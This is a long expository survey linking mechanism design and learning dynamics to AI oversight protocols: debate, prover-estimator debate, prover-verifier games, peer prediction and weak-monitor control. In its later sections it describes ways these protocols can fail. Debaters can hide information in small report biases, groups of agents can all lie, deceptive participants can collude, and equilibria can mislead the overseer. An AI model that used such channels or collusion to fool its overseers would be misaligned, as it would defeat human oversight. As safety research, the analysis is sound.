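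After a challenge to an announcement of 240, refusing the new offer costs the buyer 15 and the seller 745, the difference between receiving 495 and paying 250. A buyer who is angry about the fine can therefore take revenge very cheaply. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Online Appendix for Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, model such revenge as a willingness to give up some of one's own money to reduce the other person's. The buyer needs to be willing to give up only about 2 cents for every dollar the seller loses. A seller who expects a refusal would have to give up 425 to cost the buyer 335 by challenging, or about $1.27 for every dollar the buyer loses.

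In the 2014 study, Fehr and colleagues also tried smaller fines, which were still large enough that selfish players would do best by telling the truth. Buyers refused 65 percent of the offers that followed small understatements, and they told the truth only 34.5 percent of the time. Traders kept the mechanism in 36 percent of cases. Another treatment gave buyers more to gain from honesty. They told fewer small lies, but some overstated the value because they feared that a seller would challenge even a truthful report. Traders kept that version in 35 percent of cases.

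So a short chain of reasoning doesn't guarantee success, and doubts about other people's reasoning can also make a mechanism fail within two steps. In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues tested a mechanism of the same type and found that traders often lied even when both knew the value exactly. Many of the lies came from people who doubted that their partner would behave rationally.

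The 1992 mechanism is less exposed to retaliation than this one, which replaces the long list of reports with one large fine and a chance to challenge. In the 1992 mechanism, the fines are small and the rules impose them automatically, so no player has to accuse another. Players also submit all their reports before they learn what anyone else has done, so they have no later move in which to retaliate.

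Later designs suggest that designers don't have to choose between long chains of reasoning and angry players. In *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) used their model of retaliation to build a new mechanism, which achieved high rates of truth-telling and efficiency. It gives sellers a reason to feel aggrieved in exactly the cases where they should challenge, so their wish to retaliate encourages them to challenge.

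Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023), in *Getting dynamic implementation to work*, returned to simultaneous reports in a two-stage mechanism. In theory, it fully implements any social choice function when the players know the state, and this result is robust to small doubts about the state. The prediction relies on *initial rationalizability*, which assumes that players begin by believing in one another's rationality but doesn't limit what they may believe after a surprising move. This avoids the paradox of backward induction without requiring players to submit everything at once. In experiments, the mechanism did well at inducing truthful reports, whether or not the players knew the state exactly. It outperformed several earlier mechanisms on truth-telling and efficiency, and people were willing to use it when they had the choice.

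## Players that learn from rewards instead of reasoning

Players can also reach the surviving strategies by trial and error. In the coordination game with ten pieces and a fine of 50, a system that adjusts to its own earnings will gradually stop opening with b, even if it doesn't represent an opponent at all. Once both players have mostly stopped, they learn to avoid b in the second piece in the same way. Players who learn like this don't need the layers of belief about each other's rationality that the classical argument requires.

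### Which learning rules get there

In *Adaptive and sophisticated learning in normal form games*, Milgrom and Roberts (1991) call learning *adaptive* if a player eventually drops every strategy that is dominated given what the opponents have played recently. This covers a broad class of learning rules. They proved that when all players in a finite game learn this way, they end up using only strategies that survive iterated strict dominance. If only one combination of strategies survives, play settles on it.

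Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, prove a similar result for *domination-avoiding* algorithms. An action is empirically dominated if one particular alternative would have earned more in almost every round so far, and a domination-avoiding algorithm almost never plays such actions in the long run. If every player uses one of these algorithms, the share of rounds in which anyone plays an iteratively dominated action falls to zero. The class includes *fictitious play*, which replies to the average of the opponents' past actions, and *multiplicative weights*, which shifts probability towards actions that have earned more. The theorem covers only strategies dominated by a single other strategy, so it applies to the 1992 mechanism with the small fine on every false report, but not to the version without that fine.

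Some well-regarded learning rules fall outside the class. A player's *external regret* is how much more the player would have earned by always playing the best single action. Nisan and Zerah construct two competing sellers whose average external regret goes to zero even though they reach arbitrarily high collusive prices.

Far-sighted learners can fail too. *Q-learning* includes later rewards when it estimates an action's value. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues, which prompted Nisan and Zerah's work, Q-learning sellers typically captured about 70 percent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. Nisan and Zerah explain that each seller can learn that a price cut now leads to low earnings later. Similarly, two far-sighted players who repeatedly played the coordination game might learn to play b throughout, because they would earn 150 each after the fines instead of 100.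 The elimination argument applies only to learners that ignore how one play affects later ones.

### Staying at the truth

In *Adaptive Dynamics and the Implementation Problem with Complete Information*, Cabrales (1996) asked whether learners would reach the equilibria of well-known mechanisms and stay there. In his model, a group of individuals fills each player's role. One individual at a time may switch to a message that does at least as well as their current one against what everyone else is sending, and every such message has some chance of being chosen.

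With some extra assumptions, learners following these dynamics reach a desired outcome and stay there in a version of Maskin's mechanism, which uses the much-criticized integer game. Whenever the players disagree, at least one of them is worse off than under the desired outcome, and that player can gain by telling the truth and naming a higher number.

Learners also reach the equilibrium of Abreu and Matsushima's 1994 exact mechanism, but they can drift away from it. At the equilibrium, some false messages earn exactly as much as true ones, so players can move between them until the outcome changes.

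In the 1992 mechanism a lie always lowers the liar's payoff, but Cabrales points out that the loss shrinks as the designer demands more accuracy. Learners who ignore small enough losses will then drift as they do in the 1994 mechanism. In the earlier buyer-seller example, a false first report could lower a trader's payoff by as little as 0.02, about 0.14 percent of the most a trader could gain from the main decision.

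Cabrales and Serrano (2011), in *Implementation in adaptive better-response dynamics*, studied which rules at least one mechanism can exactly implement when players myopically move towards better replies. They found a condition similar to Maskin's monotonicity, which they call *quasimonotonicity*. Under this condition, if a rule selects an outcome in one state, and everything that each player ranks strictly below it stays strictly below it in a second state, the rule must select that outcome in the second state too.

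With at least three players, quasimonotonicity is enough if each player has something strictly worse than every wanted outcome. The designer can then punish any player who is alone in departing from the truth, which stops the drift. In a laboratory experiment that Cabrales and Serrano cite, a similar mechanism produced the wanted outcome 80 percent of the time. Designers who want exact outcomes therefore face much the same limit with learners as they do in Nash equilibrium. The 1992 mechanism avoids that limit by accepting a small error, but its small margins make it less stable.

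### Why past success slows learning

A proof that learners eventually arrive doesn't say how long they take. Wu, Xu and Yao (2021), in *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination*, studied this with a game they call "diamond in the rough". With three actions each and a penalty of 30, its payoffs before rescaling are:

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
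| Row plays 1 | 1, 1 | 1, −30 | 1, −30 |
| Row plays 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, −30 |
| Row plays 3 | −30, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 3 |

For Row, action 2 dominates action 1. Once Row's action 1 is deleted, action 2 dominates action 1 for Column. Action 3 then dominates action 2, first for Row and then for Column. Both players do best at the end of the elimination, but a player who moves ahead of the other incurs the penalty. With K actions each, the elimination takes 2K − 2 steps.

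Wu and colleagues proved that a large family of standard algorithms, including multiplicative weights and fictitious play, needs exponentially many rounds to finish. These algorithms add up each action's past rewards and never weight new rewards more than old ones. If the penalty is large enough, there is at least a one in four chance that after 3^(K−2) rounds one player still plays the equilibrium action with essentially zero probability. With K = 20 actions, that is about 387 million rounds. The result holds even if players see what every action would have earned.

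The delay comes from the scores that learners accumulate for each action. An action can build up a high score while the opponent is still playing actions it will later drop. Once the high-scoring action becomes dominated, the learner needs new evidence in proportion to the time already elapsed before it abandons that action, so each elimination multiplies the total time.

The same thing happens in the ten-piece coordination game. Suppose two players who use fictitious play both start with ten b's. Adding one more a gains 30 against past lists with the same number of a's, but loses 20 against every past list with fewer. The players therefore add another a only after submitting lists with the current number for about two-thirds as many rounds as they spent on lists with fewer. The total number of rounds grows by a factor of about 5/3 with each a, and the players need 171 rounds before they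 first submit ten a's, compared with ten rounds if they replied only to the previous round.

With T pieces and a fine of F, each new a multiplies the number of rounds needed by F/(F − 200/T). If the fine is 10 and there are 40 pieces, this factor is 2, and the players need more than 500 billion rounds. Using more pieces reduces the number of rounds, but only to about e^(200/F), or 485 million for a fine of 10. Splitting the decision lets a designer replace a large fine with a small one, but learners of this kind then take exponentially longer.

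Wu and colleagues address this problem by giving old rewards less weight. After round t, their algorithm, Exp3-DH, multiplies every action's old score by (t/(t + 1))^β before adding the new reward. In their experiment with 20 actions, they set β to 40, so a reward from halfway through the history counts for about a trillionth as much as a new one. The algorithm also keeps trying every action with a small probability that falls slowly over time. If all players use it, they eliminate every iteratively dominated action in a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the size of the game and the inverse of the smallest margin.

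In that experiment, Exp3-DH did clearly better than five other algorithms, which completed only 5 or 6 of the 38 eliminations in 100 million rounds. *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (2022) presents a faster algorithm for the same task.

Long eliminations also occur in games that weren't specially built, since Alon and colleagues found that when iterated dominance solves a random game, the number of rounds grows rapidly with the number of actions. The 1992 mechanism poses a further difficulty because Wu and colleagues' bound also grows with the number of messages, which can be astronomically large. A practical learner would have to adjust each report separately instead of keeping a score for every complete message, and the theorem doesn't cover such a learner.

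### Regret matching in a simulated market

Banerjee and colleagues simulated the buyer and seller with a learning rule called *regret matching*, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000. After each round, a trader calculates its regret for each message, which is how much more it would have earned on average by sending that message in every round so far. It then picks randomly among the messages with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to their regrets. If three messages have regrets of 3, 1 and −2, the trader sends the first with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 1/4. The trader needs to know what messages the other has sent, but not the other's preferences.

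Hart and Mas-Colell showed that regret-based learning makes the long-run frequencies of play approach the set of *correlated equilibria*. In a correlated equilibrium, players' choices may be linked, as if they had all seen the same coin toss, and no player can gain by changing their own choice alone. For example, the editor's two reviewers from the opening example could both tell the truth on heads and both lie on tails. Neither would gain by switching alone, and the editor would be wrong half the time.

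The theorem doesn't determine where in the set learners will end up, so a designer wants the set to contain only one point. Banerjee and colleagues built their mechanism to have a unique correlated equilibrium, in which the traders get the outcome the designer wants. The 1992 mechanism also meets this requirement, because any game that iterated strict dominance reduces to a single combination of strategies has only one correlated equilibrium.

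In the simulations, the object was worth 12 to the buyer and cost the seller 8, and the right price was 10. The traders began by choosing messages uniformly at random.

| Mechanism | Approximate rounds to converge |
|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues' mechanism | 200 |
| Chen and colleagues' mechanism for Nash equilibrium | 2,500 or more |
| The same mechanism with dictator lotteries always possible | 5,000 |

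The last of these resembles the 1992 mechanism but has no long list of pieces and no fine for the first deviator. Its lotteries kept producing payments throughout the run, and these outweighed the gains from trade. Banerjee and colleagues did not simulate the original many-piece mechanism, but they conjecture that it would converge even more slowly because it has more messages. All the runs they present used the same value and cost, so the figures are better evidence of how the three mechanisms rank than of their exact speeds.

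The theory behind these simulations also has a gap. To guarantee correlated equilibrium, a learner has to check, for each message it has sent, whether sending a different one in just those rounds would have earned it more. Banerjee and colleagues' formula instead measures external regret, which compares each message with the trader's whole history. The traders still reached the right outcome, but Nisan and Zerah's colluding sellers show that low external regret doesn't guarantee that outcome.

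Even the stronger guarantee can be weak in practice. Wu and colleagues consider a diamond-in-the-rough game with ten actions and a penalty of 10. After 10 trillion rounds, one of the fastest known algorithms guarantees that no player could gain more than a billionth by switching. Play that meets this standard may still never include the equilibrium, and may give the players at most half of what they would earn at the equilibrium. When margins are tiny, players can be far from the equilibrium and still have almost nothing to gain by switching.

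### Margins smaller than the noise

The simulated traders could calculate exactly what each message would have earned. In practice, rewards are often noisy, which makes the mechanism's small margins hard to detect. A rough estimate, not taken from these studies, gives an idea of the scale.

Suppose the coordination game has a fine of 0.6 and 500 pieces. Choosing a instead of b in the piece that players are currently learning about then guarantees a gain of only 0.2. Suppose rewards also vary from play to play with a standard deviation of 50, for reasons unrelated to the choice. The average of n plays has a typical error of 50/√n, which falls to 0.2 only when n reaches (50/0.2)², or 62,500, so a learner needs roughly that many plays to tell the two strategies apart. For the gain to be twice the typical error in the difference between the two averages, the learner would need about 500,000 plays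 of each strategy.

The players also have to learn the margins in sequence, just as elimination has to take the pieces in order. If each piece takes 62,500 samples, 500 pieces take about 31 million. If the designer cut the fine to a tenth and used ten times as many pieces, each piece would need 100 times as many samples and the whole process 1,000 times as many. Comparing both strategies under identical conditions would reduce the number of samples needed, because much of the noise would cancel out.

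### How many steps language models take

Language models can also work through an elimination in words before they act. A common test is a game in which players name a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. On the usual scale, described in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025), a first-level player expects random guesses averaging 50 and names 33.33. Players at the next two levels name 22.22 and 14.81, and unlimited reasoning leads to 0. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, cites a 2025 comparison in which people guessed around 37 and leading models around 18, which is between the second and third levels. As with people, stopping early may reflect a model's predictions about other players rather than a limit to its reasoning.

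Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, avoided this ambiguity by telling models how deeply the opponent reasons. They also chose payoffs so that each level up to at least the ninth has its own action. In one game, players ask for an amount from 50 to 70 and receive it, plus a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly 2 less than the opponent. A level-0 player, who doesn't think about the opponent, asks for 70, a level-1 player asks for 68, and a level-10 player asks for 50.

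Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro were tested on four games, at depths from 1 to 10. In a second condition, the models saw 30 of the opponent's past moves and had to infer the level themselves. The table gives the share of exactly correct actions, with the past moves at their least noisy setting.

| Game | Told the level: Sonnet 4.6 | Told the level: other three models | Shown past moves: all four models |
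|---|---|---|---|
| Modified request game | 49% | 89–91% | 81–91% |
| All-pay auction | 54% | 88–93% | 10–18% |
| Nash demand game | 49% | 84–88% | under 3% |
| Five-player ring game | 41% | 71–87% | 55–66% |

When told the level, three of the models could usually carry out up to ten steps. Beyond the fourth level, Sonnet usually stopped one step short, though it calculated each best reply correctly. Inferring the opponent's depth was much harder in three of the four games. That task is closer to what players in the 1992 mechanism have to do if they doubt that others will complete the elimination.

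Tests on familiar games can also overstate a model's ability, because the model may remember the answer from its training text. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) reports a test that makes remembering the answer harder. The researchers hid three-by-three games inside twelve-by-twelve tables by adding actions that iterated dominance removes. Models with supervised fine-tuning succeeded about 95 percent of the time, but they failed when the added actions were random. Apparently, they could handle a larger game when iterated dominance reduced it to a small one.

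Teo found much less strategic adjustment in older and smaller models, the Qwen 2.5 family from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They played a ten-round game in which each player gains by contributing less to a common fund. People's contributions fall over the rounds, but at every model size the contributions stayed flat or rose. Telling the models which round was last did not make them stop contributing. They contributed more when the game had no fixed end. Teo takes this as a sign that they recalled a style of play suited to the type of game instead of working backwards from its end.

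None of these studies used the 1992 mechanism. A capable model may be able to reason through it despite its length, because the same argument applies to every piece, so one proof by induction covers them all. The model would still have to expect the other players to act on that proof.

### What training has to try

A model that reasons at run time needs to know the rules and payoffs and to predict what the others will do, but it can choose well the first time it plays. A policy shaped by training needs no explanation of the game, but it needs many plays, reward differences that stand out from the noise, and opponents who are learning too. Training can also reward useful reasoning, so one model may do both, but either can succeed while the other fails. A model may learn from its rewards to play b even though it can recite the elimination, or it may always play a without being able to say why.

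Training on rewards also depends on *exploration*, which means trying actions that don't currently look best. If a model submits ten b's in every training game, it never experiences the 180 it would earn by opening with a against an opponent who does the same. Its rewards then give it no reason to change, even though its list is strictly dominated. The convergence results rule this out through different assumptions. Cabrales assumes that players try every improving message with some probability, and Cabrales and Serrano require the same for every best reply. In a related mechanism, Cabrales and Ponti (2000) found that best-reply learning reaches the wanted equilibrium if every strategy is in use at the start, while some other adaptive rules may settle on a worse one.

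Very rare exploration is not much better than none. If a model opens with *a* only once in a million games, collecting the 62,500 samples in the earlier estimate would take 62.5 billion games for the first piece alone. A designer can avoid much of that wait by making the model try the neglected reports during training.

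## What debate and peer-scoring protocols promise about their equilibria

Even with good exploration, training may settle in a bad equilibrium if the protocol has one. Some theorems about oversight protocols show only that honest play is an equilibrium, while others apply to every equilibrium of a given kind.

### What the zero-sum rule settles

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the original version of debate, with two AI systems and a human judge. Each debater states an answer, possibly the same one, and they then take turns making short statements. Each tries to maximize its probability of winning, so the game is *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

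A player gets the same payoff in every Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. Suppose debater 1 won with probability 0.6 in one equilibrium and 0.5 in another. If debater 1 plays its strategy from the first equilibrium against debater 2's strategy from the second, debater 1 must win at least 0.6 of the time, or debater 2 would have gained by switching in the first equilibrium. But debater 1 must also win at most 0.5 of the time, or it would have gained by switching in the second. Both can't be true, so the two equilibria must give debater 1 the same payoff. That common payoff is called the game's *value*.

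Because debate is zero-sum, two debaters can't both gain from a joint lie, as the editor's two reviewers can. The zero-sum rule also makes learning easier. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) points out that minimizing external regret is enough to reach equilibrium in a zero-sum debate, though not in games generally.

But we can't tell from the value whether the debaters are honest. Suppose each debater can argue honestly or dishonestly, and an honest debater beats a dishonest one with probability w. The table gives debater 1's chance of winning.

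| | Debater 2 is honest | Debater 2 is dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Debater 1 is honest | 1/2 | w |
| Debater 1 is dishonest | 1 − w | 1/2 |

Honesty strictly dominates if w is 0.6, dishonesty strictly dominates if w is 0.4, and every combination of strategies is an equilibrium if w is exactly 1/2. The value is 1/2 in all three cases, so a designer who saw only the debaters' win rates couldn't tell which case held.

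Irving and colleagues based their case on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would put w above 1/2. They treated this claim as an empirical question and wrote that, if it holds, one can hope that both debaters try to tell the truth in all Nash equilibria.

"AI Safety via Debate" proves that, with an idealized judge, any problem in PSPACE has a fast judging procedure under which optimal play gives the right answer. PSPACE includes many problems far too hard for the judge to solve alone, such as counting the primes below a huge number. In that debate, Alice states the count for the whole range and for its lower half, which implies a count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. They keep halving until one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. A range of 2^100 numbers takes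 about 100 halvings. Bob can't win if Alice starts with the true count, and he can always win if she doesn't, so the debater who is right wins in every equilibrium. But the theorem lets the debaters use unlimited computation.

### A correct verdict in every equilibrium

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which an honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation. Debater A writes out a step-by-step argument that the answer is yes. Debater B argues for no and can stop the debate at any step it disputes. The judge then uses human judgement to check only that step. A's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts, and B's is the probability that the judge rejects.

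Each side has an honest strategy that works against any opponent, even one with unlimited computation. In the version with noisy human judgements, the judge accepts with probability at least 3/5 if the answer is yes and A is honest, and with probability at most 2/5 if the answer is no and B is honest.

Together with the value argument, this covers every Nash equilibrium. If the answer is yes, A can secure 3/5 by being honest, so A gets at least that much in every equilibrium. The same holds for B if the answer is no. The verdict is therefore right at least 60 percent of the time in every equilibrium. The designer can raise that figure to 99 percent by repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority verdict.

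A designer can get the right verdict from every equilibrium without making the equilibrium unique, but the conditions are demanding. People must be able to verify the whole argument in principle, the answer must not change much when their judgements shift slightly, and the honest strategy must be one that the debaters can learn. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but the constants in the proof make it very large. Even if the answer's probability never shifts by more than the judgements do, the judge samples about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. A later paper, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), studies protocols for the same kind of computation with a single prover, so there is no contest between debaters.

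Debaters who produce the right verdict can still choose what else to tell the judge. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analysed the version with noisy judgements, in which A reports a probability at every step. Small biases in these reports don't affect who wins, so A can use them to pass on information about a question the judge never asked. The amount of information grows with the square of the bias and can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues suggest checking successive reports for persistent bias, though this gives the judge more work.

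### When the prover commits first

Doubly-efficient debate requires A to write out the whole argument. In a *recursive* debate, A splits a claim into parts, B picks one to dispute, and they split that part in turn. The recursive debate is much shorter, but A can split a false claim so that nobody can find the false part.

Suppose A claims that a large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, but they would have to factor it to find a range where A's claim is false. B will usually dispute the claim about a range that has no factor, and lose. In this *obfuscated arguments problem*, the value of the game for debaters with limited computation favours the wrong verdict.

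Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let B express uncertainty instead of having to find the flaw. Their protocol, first circulated in 2025, works as follows:

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward if a random draw from that probability matches its answer.
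2. The prover states whether the estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. The prover gains if these imply that the earlier estimate was wrong in the direction it named, and loses if they imply the opposite.
4. The prover picks a subclaim and the process repeats. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

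Suppose the estimator gave a claim a probability of 0.9 and the prover called that too high. If the estimator's next answers imply a probability of 0.6, the prover gains 0.3 times the weight of that round. The estimator loses the same amount, so the game is zero-sum.

In the factoring example with ten ranges, the estimator can report that the number is almost certainly not prime and that each range has a 10 percent chance of containing the factor. These estimates are consistent, and a prover who also can't find the factor can't predict which of them is wrong.

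An honest prover now faces a new danger, because if a true conclusion depends on ten true subclaims, the estimator can give each a 10 percent chance of being false and thereby imply that the conclusion is false. The theorem therefore requires the argument to be *ρ-stable*, meaning that errors of probability at most ε in each subclaim can make the conclusion wrong with probability at most ρε. A conclusion that needs all ten subclaims has a ρ of 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. Critics would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. The 2026 version corrects an error in how the earlier one defined stability.

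The protocol needs stability only so that true arguments can win. An estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can keep the prover from gaining from false arguments, whether or not those arguments are stable. The bound on that extra computation grows about eightfold with each additional subclaim per round, so the prover can use only a few subclaims per round.

The main theorem uses a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the leader, here the prover, commits to a strategy and the other player replies as well as it can. If the prover can answer all its own subclaims and make a stable argument on nearly every question, it answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly in *every* approximate Stackelberg equilibrium.

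The proof compares the prover's payoffs from honesty and dishonesty. Let V be what an honest prover earns on a question where these conditions hold. By committing to honesty, the prover can earn at least (1 − 2ε)V on average. If it commits to answering a share γ of questions wrongly, some estimator can limit its average payoff to (1 − γ + ε)V. In an approximate equilibrium, each player may fall short of its best payoff by up to εV. The dishonest commitment can therefore be part of such an equilibrium only if γ is below 5ε. If ε is 0.01, the prover answers more than 95 percent of questions correctly.

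V can be tiny, because it equals 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate with d rounds of splitting. With a ρ of 4 and five rounds, V is 1/4,096. To guarantee 95 percent accuracy, training must bring both players to within about 2.4 millionths of their best payoffs, although the final round alone can change the payoff by up to 1. Small margins also slow learners in the 1992 mechanism. Stability still helps compared with ordinary recursive debate. With six subclaims per round, an estimator choosing at random would catch a single hidden flaw about once in 7,776 debates, while the new protocol needs on the order of 4^5, or 1,024, debates to give a useful training signal.

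The theorem doesn't cover equilibria in which the prover doesn't lead. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, to approximate the right order of moves. The prover's average payoff also provides a check on training, because it falls below a known threshold if the prover can't make stable arguments that it knows to be correct.

### When the verifier commits first

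In a *prover-verifier game*, a stronger model learns to write solutions that a weaker model can check. In earlier work, this reduced accuracy. A model trained to be both correct and checkable scored 60 percent on a grade-school mathematics test, while one trained only to be correct scored 80 percent. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) separate solving problems from making the solutions checkable. They first train a solver and then leave it unchanged, and a translator rewrites its solutions in checkable form.

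The translator earns a reward in its faithful role for keeping the solver's answer and convincing the verifier, and in its sneaky role for convincing the verifier of a wrong answer. The verifier's payoff depends on how accurately it separates correct solutions from incorrect ones.

Kim and Lee prove that when the verifier leads, in *every* Stackelberg equilibrium the translator keeps the solver's answer, the verifier fully accepts the translator's correct solutions, and the verifier gives no credence to any incorrect solution. They prove this by noting that a perfect verifier would make no errors, so the leader would not choose a worse one. If some incorrect solution could fool the verifier, the sneaky translator would use it and lower the verifier's score.

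These equilibria can still contain wrong answers, because a faithful translator keeps the solver's mistakes. The verifier also needs the true answers during training, which a supervisor often won't have for the hardest questions. In the experiment, the solver got 57.0 percent of mathematics problems right and the translator 56.9 percent, compared with 22.3 percent for a single model trained to do both jobs. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

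### More than two debaters

The value argument applies only to two players with opposed payoffs. Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, shows how much can change with more than two players. In the paper's setup, several AI agents know which of two answers is right, and each states an answer in turn after hearing the earlier ones. If they all agree, the human must accept their answer. Otherwise, they present evidence over many rounds, and the answer backed by more agents wins. In a tie, the answer that is easier to support wins.

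In Sornwanee's model, each agent mainly wants the human to select it, and all agents who gave the winning answer have an equal chance of selection. The agents also slightly prefer the human to be wrong, but the true answer is easier to support. Sornwanee proves that if both effects are small, all agents tell the truth when their number is even and all lie when it is odd.

With two agents, the second can always win by telling the truth, and it wins alone if the first has lied, so the first tells the truth too. With three agents, if the first two disagree, the third decides the outcome. It has a one-in-two chance of being selected whichever side it joins, so its slight preference for the human to be wrong leads it to lie. The second agent foresees this and lies whatever the first has said, so the first lies as well. If the agents instead slightly prefer the human to be right, and the false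 answer is easier to support, they tell the truth when their number is odd and lie when it is even.

The solution concept is *subgame perfect equilibrium*, which requires each player's choice at every point in the game to be best for that player, given what will follow. It predicts a single answer in each case, so a designer who checked only for a unique prediction could still choose the wrong number of agents.

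### Scoring answers against each other

*Peer prediction* scores a player's answer by how much it helps predict someone else's. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to language models. A weaker model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after seeing a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. The expert scores higher for more accurate predictions.

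When all the players share the same prior beliefs, honest reporting is a Bayesian equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any player a higher expected payoff. Other equilibria remain, however. Suppose two reviewers think a paper is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and their honest impressions agree 90 percent of the time.

| Reports | Average score for predicting the other reviewer |
|---|---|
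| Both honest | 0.37 |
| One reviewer alone reverses every report | −1.39 |
| Both reverse every report | 0.37 |
| Both always report "sound", and the expert expects it | 0 |

A reviewer who lies alone does badly. But if both reviewers reverse their reports, they agree as often as before, so the expert's predictions remain accurate and the scores don't change. This equilibrium ties with honesty for the highest payoff. If the expert kept expecting honest reviewers, both could earn 0.59 by always reporting "sound", more than they get for honesty. The payoff ranking therefore depends on the expert adjusting to what the reviewers do.

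Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate result for players with different priors. If the priors come from the same population and there are enough participants and experts, honesty is probably close to an equilibrium. The number required can be large. The formula requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts when there are four possible answers, the tolerance is 0.1, the chance of failure is 5 percent and both of the theorem's measures of variation in beliefs are set to 1.

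The experiments used far fewer, yet peer prediction with an expert of only 135 million parameters restored most of the accuracy that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost after training on deceptive answers. Collusion remained a weakness, and the theorems don't address it because they cover only players who deviate alone. In one test with four participants, the deceptive ones scored higher than the honest ones once they made up at least half the group. With a much smaller expert, each participant still scored better by being honest than by switching to deception, even when most of the others were deceptive.

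Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, use peer scores to control what AI agents do as well as what they report. The designer knows what each type of agent believes about the others, but not which types are present. Each agent's reward combines a score, which compares its reported type with the other agents' reports, and a payment that cancels its own preferences over actions. An agent that disobeys faces an unlimited penalty. If no two types of an agent hold the same beliefs about the others, a large enough score makes honest, obedient play an equilibrium for any rule the agents can physically carry out.

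Their example has two agents and a state that is equally likely to be 1 or 0. In state 1, both agents receive a high signal. In state 0, one of them, chosen at random, receives a low signal. The human wants both to take action 1 in state 1 and action 0 in state 0, so the mechanism orders action 1 only if both report high. Before scaling, the scores are:

| | Other agent reports high | Other agent reports low |
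|---|---|---|
| Reports high | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Reports low | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, honesty beats lying by 2/9 for either signal. But the table also contains a bad equilibrium, in which agent 1 reports high and agent 2 reports low whatever their signals. Switching would lower agent 1's score from 1/9 to −1 and agent 2's from 1 to 7/9. In this equilibrium the mechanism always orders action 0, which is wrong half the time. Multiplying the scores by a larger number strengthens this equilibrium as much as the honest one.

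Bergemann and colleagues do not seek robust full implementation, which they call important but leave for future work. Two of their more specialized results do establish uniqueness.

### Two unique solutions

In the first, two agents observe a number θ, and each chooses an action. The human wants both actions to equal θ, but each agent prefers its own action to differ from θ by some amount, its bias. The human doesn't know the biases but knows a curve relating them, along which one falls as the other rises. Bergemann and colleagues build rewards that depend on the difference between the two actions. For every pair of biases on the curve, these rewards give a unique Nash equilibrium, in which the human's average loss can be made as small as desired.

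If the biases are always equal and opposite, the rewards reduce to a penalty for disagreement. With biases of 1 and −1 and no penalty, the agents choose θ + 1 and θ − 1, for a total squared error of 2. If the designer fines each agent 4.5 times the squared difference between their actions, they choose θ + 0.1 and θ − 0.1, and the error falls to 0.02.

As in virtual implementation, the designer accepts a small error and gets a good outcome in every equilibrium. Greater accuracy also requires more reasoning. If the actions must lie in a bounded range, iterated dominance solves this example, but each round shrinks the range by only about 18 percent, so reducing it to a hundredth of its original size takes about 23 rounds. To reduce the remaining error from 0.1 to 0.01, the designer needs a heavier fine, and shrinking the range by the same factor then takes about 230 rounds.

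This design works only if the biases lie on a known curve. If both biases are 1, the agents choose θ + 1, never disagree and pay no fine, so the human bears the full error of 2. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that the rewards cannot reach the ideal outcome when the biases may lie anywhere, and they leave open which design is best in that case.

The second result uses a weak AI to monitor a strong one. The strong AI, called the actor, observes a number θ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and prefers to miss it by some amount, its bias. The monitor sees the actor's bias but not θ, and it chooses the actor's reward schedule. The monitor has its own bias, so if it could choose freely, it would make the actor serve the monitor's preference.

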